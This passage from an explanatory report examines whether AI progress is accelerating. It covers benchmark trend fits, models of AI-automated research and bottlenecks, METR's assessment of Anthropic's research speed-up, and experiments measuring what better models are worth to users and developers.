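- a mathematics index that combines FrontierMath with several easier tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, where *t* is time and the other letters are constants to fit:

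| Curve | Formula or description | Pace it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new pace |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one bend | One change, up or down |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration |
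| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Acceleration at a constant percentage rate |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Acceleration without limit by a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether leaving out any one observation would change which curve ranked first, and prepared the data in four different ways. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

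Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts on all three came from the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's time horizons were already in logarithms, so a straight line would have meant exponential growth, and acceleration means they grew faster than exponentially over the period as a whole. Several accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

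WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend.

None of the eight curves levels off, and only the reasoning split and the broken line could have shown a slowdown, so the study is a better test of whether progress has accelerated than of whether it will soon flatten. Its three positive results also come mainly from mathematics and programming. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

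Later index scores show no slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's 137, the frontier would have reached only about 167 by then. Epoch had just changed its scoring method, but the change moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, for reasons that remain uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress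 Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

METR's newest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover longer and more open-ended tasks and support Epoch's warning about other kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings show that models are weaker at such work, but not how quickly they are improving at it.

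### From small gains in accuracy to much longer tasks

Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) is about 69. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. Accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, but the error rate has fallen tenfold and the feasible task is ten times as long.

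The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success, but METR's data contradict this. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, all six would have come out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's success evidently depended heavily on the task, perhaps because some tasks contain a step it could hardly ever do.

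One mistake within a task also makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing a model's earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record was perfect, so length itself also reduced accuracy. Earlier mistakes made larger models less accurate too, but did not have this effect on reasoning models.

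The following figures show how much the assumption matters. The last three rows use invented numbers:

| Assumption | Feasible steps at 99% accuracy | Feasible steps at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, as in the formula | 69 | 693 |
| 40% of tasks contain a step the model can never do | 18 | 182 |
| The error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step | 54 | 108 |
| The model notices and repairs half its errors | 138 | 1,386 |

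If some tasks contain a step the model cannot do, the longest task it can complete half the time is much shorter, but the tenfold gain remains. If more than half of tasks contained such a step, the model could not succeed half the time at any task length, however accurate it was on other steps. When earlier errors make later ones more likely, the tenfold gain shrinks to a doubling. Reasoning models avoid one cause of this, which may help explain why time horizons began growing faster when those models arrived.

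### Claims that AI has hit a wall

In 2024 and 2025, many people thought AI progress was stalling. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued this in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. He found GPT-5 only marginally better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. In his account, the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining larger models on more text. When that stopped working as well, companies turned to further training after pretraining, which raised scores on particular tests without the same broad gains in ability. He suggested AI might stay near its current level for a while.

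The disappointment with GPT-5 had some basis. The model scored only 3 points higher on Epoch's index than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, while the trend predicted a gain of just over 4. But Newport's forecast failed. The frontier rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another 24 in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. His explanation has held up better. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining did stall until early 2026, and the best-documented gains since his essay have been in mathematics and programming, which later training targeted.

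Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made a more formal argument in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential until it reaches an inflection point and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. They also tested the sigmoid on the same data they had used to fit it.

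The implied ceiling proved too low almost immediately. A sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling would be roughly four and a half hours at most. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest model in the data. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode on the measure, gives its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. That single estimate could be wrong, but within six months METR was facing horizons too long for its tasks to measure. METR had given a reason to distrust such fits, which is that tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of a sigmoid.

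Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It represents capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. They put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component matures, and levels off after the last inflection. On this view, past growth looked exponential because a new method produced gains whenever an old one stopped doing so, and growth will stop unless somebody finds another method.

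This second forecast departs from METR's only after about July 2026. Epoch's index and METR's longer tasks have shown no plateau since then, but a few months is too short a period to test the forecast well. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and meant only to show that existing forecasts are fragile. Their more general point does not depend on the dates, because no curve fitted to past models can show whether another method as important as reasoning is coming.

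The leading models have become hard to tell apart, which some people also see as a sign of a slowdown, but competitors can converge while all of them speed up. Stanford HAI reports that on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best models from the top four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 points a year earlier. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 97-point lead means winning about 64% of votes and a 25-point lead about 54%. The top Arena score, however, rose by 83 points between early 2023 and February 2025, and by another 98 in the following 13 months. Some of that rise may come from companies tuning their models to Arena, a concern Stanford HAI also raises.

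The latest prominent warning came in November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026) summarises its report in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel concluded that scaling, which drove the main advances of the previous five years, is running short of new high-quality data, and that compute for the best models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning. This claim about which inputs will matter does not imply that capability is already growing more slowly, and reasoning models have improved faster than the models before them. The panel may still be right about data and compute, but the recent fall in the loss of OpenAI's models makes it harder to argue that pretraining can yield little further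 improvement.

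## Whether AI research itself is getting harder

The better algorithms that the AI100 panel expects will have to come from research, which can also have diminishing returns. The return to compute is how much models improve with more compute when the methods stay fixed. The return to research effort is how much the methods improve when more people work on them or the same people get more done. One can fall while the other holds steady. For example, a tenfold increase in compute might still remove 30% of the loss above the floor, while each new method takes twice as many researchers to discover as the last.

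Effective compute can be used to separate gains due to research from gains due to spending on chips. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between an old model and a new one as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the new model using the old algorithms. If the new model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold, with a factor of two from research and a factor of two from spending on chips.

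### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe returns to research with an equation of this form:

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI algorithms could be the effective compute a lab gets from each actual operation. The growth rate of A is g, R is the research input, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers achieve. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find.

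For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This gives a simple rule:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of some outcome by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not look like more research. One of their cases was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

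Research that gets harder can still produce rapid progress. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold over about four decades, or a little under 7% a year. Each percentage point of that growth went with about five percentage points of growth in chip density, so λ/β for chips was about 5.

### When AI does the research

Human researchers do not multiply when algorithms improve, but AI researchers can. Suppose that AI does all the research on its own algorithms and that the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

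g = k × A^λ × A^(−β) = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating because each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ/β is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ/β is less than 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The following table works through two cases with invented numbers. In both, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

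| Technology level reached | Months for the doubling if β = 1 (λ/β = 0.5) | Months for the doubling if β = 0.25 (λ/β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 24 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 34 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Total | 135 | 44 |

In the loop on the left, technology keeps improving but progress slows, and the fifth doubling takes four times as long as the first. In the loop on the right, the fifth doubling takes half as long as the first, and the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into a little over six years.

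That is impossible, so the equation must leave something out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies one thing it omits, the time each trip round the loop takes. A lab has to train a better model and put it to work before that model can help build the next one. Technology could reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time rapidly approached zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any fixed date, a possibility the paper describes as neglected.

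A loop that would die out on its own can still speed up progress if the supply of chips keeps growing. The research input then grows at the combined rate of the chips and the algorithms. With a λ/β of 0.5, algorithms eventually improve at the same rate as the chip supply grows, twice as fast as they would if human researchers did the work and their numbers grew at that rate. In general, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − λ/β) as long as λ/β stays below 1. So a lab that doubles its pace with the help of AI has not shown that its progress is about to run away.

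### Experiments as a bottleneck

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It concludes that software has probably improved faster, which in its model is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and they have had more of it each year, so crediting them with all the progress overstates their productivity. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient, as in the estimates Forethought cites elsewhere, while the number of researchers grows by 50% and compute for experiments quadruples. Then λ/β is 2.7 if only researchers count as input, but 1.2 if researchers and compute matter equally.

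Even a λ/β of 1.2 would not be enough if the lab could not get more chips. AI could multiply the research labour, but if experiment compute is fixed and equally important, labour is only half of the input. That halves the strength of the loop to about 0.6, so progress would slow. For progress to accelerate, λ/β would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and the accelerating case in the table would only just keep up a constant pace.

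This calculation assumes that plenty of labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute, for instance because better researchers choose better experiments. Economists express this with a geometric mean of the two inputs. With a harmonic mean, the scarcer input matters much more:

| Research labour multiplied by | Rate of progress (geometric mean) | Rate of progress (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|
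| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Infinity | No limit | 2 times |

Under the harmonic mean, adding labour, however skilled, can at most double the rate of progress, because the lab still has to wait for its experiments.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested thinking about "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) turned this idea into a model for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. A lab divides a fixed budget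 between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the slowest tasks hold up the rest.

The parameter θ (theta) represents the strength of the bottlenecks. At 0, the tasks combine as a geometric mean, and at −1 as a harmonic mean. Jones favours a value near −1, because an earlier study he took part in estimated about that for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. He also points to economics, his own field, where a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

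Let s be the share of the research budget that originally went to tasks AI has not taken over. With θ at −1, the model says progress can speed up by at most a factor of 1/s², which happens if AI becomes infinitely good at all the other tasks. One factor of 1/s comes from the automated tasks no longer causing delay, and the other comes from spending their budget on the remaining tasks. Jones starts from figures showing that about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people.

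| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Share of the original budget for the remaining tasks | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines already do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

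Jones's standard for transformative AI is a tenfold acceleration in progress. However intelligent AI is, it cannot meet that standard until it can take over about half of the tasks people now do. Even if machines that initially did half the tasks took over all the rest, progress would speed up only 2.25 times if they performed no better than they do at their current work.

Jones expects the effect to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a superintelligence could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics would gain less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research involves both kinds of work. Much of it is programming, but testing an idea at full scale can require thousands of chips. The model also assumes that a lab can buy unlimited amounts of everything at current prices. If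 chips were the bottleneck and no more were for sale, the lab could not benefit from shifting its budget toward them, and the speed-up would be at most 1/s.

The limits in the table also apply only to the initial speed-up. Jones cites evidence from Bloom and colleagues that further progress gets harder for both Moore's law and economic growth, and infers that a surge in AI would speed up such trends more at first than in the long run.

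### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on whether AI was speeding up work at the leading labs. METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

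The published part of the case rests mainly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives METR's 95% confidence interval for that figure as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than others are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

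METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The finding is relevant to research effort because the extra progress must have come from somewhere else. METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic similarly reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is accelerating its work. The company says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor by itself, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

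Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate λ/β. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

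The assessment is good evidence that one company's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers, and fair evidence that AI is a large part of the reason. It does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

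Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. For example, Forethought cites twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, and doubling that pace means 144-fold growth in a year. If compute still supplies a factor of four, algorithms have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast as before.

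Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a lower range of two to three times for the algorithms. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on assumptions about experiments. In July, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to work only about 3.5 times as fast for overall research and development to double its speed. METR also warned against relying on the amount of code researchers produce, because AI might be speeding them up more than twentyfold on code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much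 as what they used to write.

Cotra argues that if each acceleration helps produce the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and one year of faster progress cannot establish that.

### The evidence for scepticism

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

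The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and that automating the process need not produce faster progress. Many software companies released products only moderately faster when AI began writing nearly all their code, and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while the work between tasks, which is hard to define, stays with people and limits the pace. In Jones's model, this remaining work is the share of the budget that AI never reaches.

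A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He gave no figures and has an interest in making his lab look advanced. His remark is compatible with the October report, though the two seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs ever more research input to keep its pace, and AI could supply much of that input without progress accelerating. DeepMind's steady index is evidence against a large speed-up there, but not against AI being important to its research. It also does not contradict METR, which studied another company with a different index.

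In September, before METR's assessment came out, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam made the most detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress that is very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may do so too, and that better data are needed.

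Naam estimates the loop's present strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the strength at which a loop just sustains itself. By the formula for a loop below that threshold, AI would then speed up progress by between 11% and 25%. METR's central estimate is much higher. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it by about 80%, which corresponds to a strength of 0.44. The conversion is crude because the formula assumes the loop has settled, whereas AI's share of the work at Anthropic is still rising. But with METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, AI would account for an increase of about 24%, just within Naam's range. Its upper figure of 3 times would imply a strength of about 0.6.

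## What a more capable model is worth to its users

Faster progress in the lab benefits users only if the resulting models help them get more done or give them answers they like better. Researchers have measured these benefits by giving people different models and comparing their work, and by studying which models people choose.

### An experiment with 13 models

The most direct test is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly online, after screening out about 90% of applicants. He randomly assigned each participant to work alone or with one of 13 language models. In one task, managers had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, checking its figures against two long International Monetary Fund documents. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants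 earned $15 per task, or $30 if experienced professionals graded their work at least 5 out of 7.

Having any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points, from about 3.3 to 3.9. It also raised basic pay per minute, a measure of speed, by 81% in Merali's headline comparison, which adjusts for profession and task. In the raw data the gain was 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47. Even the 50% figure overstates the typical time saved, because the average time per task fell by only about 6%, too little to distinguish from chance.

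A few very fast workers can produce this pattern. Suppose one person takes 10 minutes over a $15 task and another takes 40. Their pay rates average 94 cents a minute. If AI cuts the first person's time to 5 minutes and does nothing for the second, the average rate rises by 80%, but average time falls by only 10%.

Merali mainly studied how much a better model adds, and found that each year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in task time. However, he assigned people without AI a model release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the 8% partly reflects the benefit of having a model at all.

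Merali reports that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in time among AI users, but his fitted slope implies 5.9% less time, which is equivalent to 6.3% more work per hour. The estimate is based on 316 people, and the data are compatible with anything from 16% less time to 6% more.

Merali divides the annual gain between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which at his estimated slope accounts for 4.8 points of a total annual gain of 8.3%. He credits the other 3.5 points to algorithms, although this remainder also includes users' growing skill and any error in the other two figures. These numbers give a split of 58% for compute and 42% for algorithms, which he uses elsewhere in the paper. His headline split is 56% and 44%, but the estimate for compute is so uncertain that the difference matters little.

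### The savings in money

At $60 an hour, a 25-minute task costs $25 in labour. An 8% saving is two minutes, or $2. A 6.3% saving from ten times the training compute is about a minute and a half, or $1.58. If the 8% annual improvement continued, the savings would develop as follows:

| Years of model progress | Minutes per task | Labour cost per task | Saved by the latest year | Tasks per eight-hour day |
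|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | $25.00 | – | 19.2 |
| 1 | 23.0 | $23.00 | $2.00 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 21.2 | $21.16 | $1.84 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 19.5 | $19.47 | $1.69 | 24.7 |

Each year's improvement in AI saves less time on a given task than the previous year's, but it produces a larger increase in the number of tasks a user can finish in a day. Returns therefore diminish for a user with a fixed amount of work and increase for a user with an unlimited supply of equally valuable work.

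Two dollars is a small sum, but many people can use the same model. If a million people each did four such tasks a day for 250 days a year, one year of model progress would save them $2 billion a year. But Altman's argument requires value to rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in resources, and in this experiment ten times the training compute made people only about 6% more productive. For value to rise tenfold, most of the increase would have to come from new users or new kinds of work.

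Merali also estimates that AI could raise productivity across the US economy by about 20% over ten years. He starts with the 81% gain in pay per minute and adds improvements of 8% a year for five years, the midpoint of the decade, to reach 175%. He multiplies this by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) and by labour's share of their cost (57%). If he had started with the raw gain of 50%, the result would be about 14.5%. Both figures hold only if gains on half-hour tasks carry over to a fifth of all the work in the economy.

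### Better answers without better work

Merali's most surprising finding is about quality. For this part he used only analysis and writing tasks, which a model could complete without help, and had experts grade both the models' own answers and the participants' work.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People using weaker models | about 4.3 |
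| The strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People using the strongest models | about 4.3 |

When models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, but the grades of people using those models did not rise. Although the sample was small, the range of uncertainty for assisted work, from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of about 0.27, excludes a gain of 0.51. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse.

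Merali suggests that users aim for a fixed standard and stop there. But stopping there cost them money. The best models averaged more than 6 on their own, and the $15 bonus required a 5, so participants would usually have earned it by submitting the model's answer unchanged. The average assisted grade was below 5. Perhaps people could not recognise work better than their own, or perhaps they gave the models poorer instructions than the researchers did. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

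A gain in a model's ability may therefore be worth a lot when people use the model's output directly, and very little when a less able person rewrites it. Removing that person would help only on tasks where the model is better and its mistakes are no worse than the person's.

The participants also used the models through a simple text chat window with few tools. The experiment did not include agents, which can operate other software and carry out many steps by themselves. Merali warns that this setup may understate what current models can do, especially on tasks such as making slides or building a project schedule in a spreadsheet. AI raised total pay by only $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks.

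He also found that newer models cut time by 10.7% a year on analysis and writing but by only 4.8% on tasks that needed other software. This contrast is weak, because the figures become about 10.5% and 9.6% with a full set of controls for participants' backgrounds. The difference between the two kinds of task in how much AI helps is clearer than any difference in how fast it is improving.

### Estimating value from votes

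Many people use AI for free, so their payments are a poor measure of its value to them. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most users would pay and what they do pay. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) does this with votes from LMArena (also called Arena), where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question.

He first estimates what makes an answer attractive. Each answer gets a utility, a number representing how much the user likes it. If the two answers have utilities a and b, the chance that the first wins is

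P(first wins) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)

The 1 stands for the option to vote that both answers are bad. Utility depends partly on the model's capabilities, including its test scores, and partly on the style of the answer, such as its length, tone and use of tables. The weights differ between people and questions. On average, a model that scores 10 points higher on a 100-point index of intelligence, all else equal, wins about 58% of votes that favour one answer.

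Caoui then calculates how much users gain from being able to choose among all the models on the market. He adjusts the mix of questions to match what people ask ChatGPT, because LMArena attracts more programmers. The value of a set of models is the logarithm of the sum of e^u over all of them, where u is each model's expected utility. Between July 2024 and July 2025, this value rose by 38% for users who pick the best model for each question, and by 54% for users who stick with one company.

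To separate intelligence from style, he gives every 2025 model the average style of the 2024 models and repeats the calculation. For users who switch freely, the steps are:

| Set of models | Value (utility units) |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 4.60 |
| July 2025, with 2024 style | 5.66 |
| July 2025, as released | 6.35 |

The first step accounts for 1.06 of the 1.75 units gained, so Caoui attributes 61% of the gain to intelligence. The share is 71% for coding and 56% for practical guidance, where presentation matters more. For users who stay with one company, the overall share is 58%.

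The 61% includes more than intelligence, because new models also give users more choice. Under the formula, doubling the number of models adds 0.69 units even if every new model is exactly as good as an old one. That would be about 40% of the total gain.

Votes don't include prices, so Caoui needs another source to convert utility into money. He uses a survey estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024. An increase of 38% or 54% would be worth $37.40 or $52.90 per user a month. If the true starting value were $50, the gains would be about half as large.

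The percentages also depend on Caoui's arbitrary choice to set the average utility of rejecting both answers to zero. Adding one unit to every utility, including that one, would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but lower the increases to about 31% and 42%. The choice of zero also explains most of the difference between his two estimates, since users gain almost the same number of units in both cases (1.75 and 1.83).

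Caoui adds that LMArena's users may notice small differences more than most people do, which would make his estimates too high. On the other hand, he leaves out people who began using AI because it improved. The study is good evidence that users preferred the newer models and that intelligence was a large part of the reason, but its dollar figures are much less reliable.

Improvements can also help some users but not others. Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge gave more popular answers to every kind of question. Models with higher coding scores gave more popular answers to questions about mathematics and programming, but less popular answers to at least half of questions about writing, casual conversation or information. A company that tunes its next model for programming may make it slightly worse for someone who wants help with a letter.

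### What developers buy

Software developers usually pay for each token, so their choices are closer to those in an ordinary market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection.

Demand for intelligence varied widely by task. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. When tokens are ranked by the intelligence of the model that produced them, even a token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best available. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the extra intelligence of frontier models does not seem to justify their higher prices.

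But buyers did want better models once they could afford them. Prices for a given level of intelligence fell sharply, yet the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 because firms switched to more capable models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a new version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. In a passage quoted in the German-language newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they report that the median token came from a model with an intelligence score of 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year.

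The 2025 study also estimates how strongly use responds to price. Its preferred short-run elasticity is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and leaves total spending almost unchanged. The estimate comes from daily price differences between companies offering the same model, so some of the response comes from customers switching suppliers. Demand in the whole market probably responds less in the short run.

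Over longer periods, developers can build new products around cheaper AI. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), its customers' paid tokens grew 52-fold from early January to late November 2026, while the average price per token fell by 84%. If price alone had caused this, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But models also improved in those months and developers found new uses for them, so much of the growth might have happened without the price cuts.

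*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models mainly attract new users, while others take demand from competitors. The larger study found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older ones, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately drawing users away from other models. An upgrade that replaces its predecessor adds only the difference in value between the two, however well it sells. A model that brings in new work can be worth much more than you would expect from its test scores.

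### Whether buyers have enough capability

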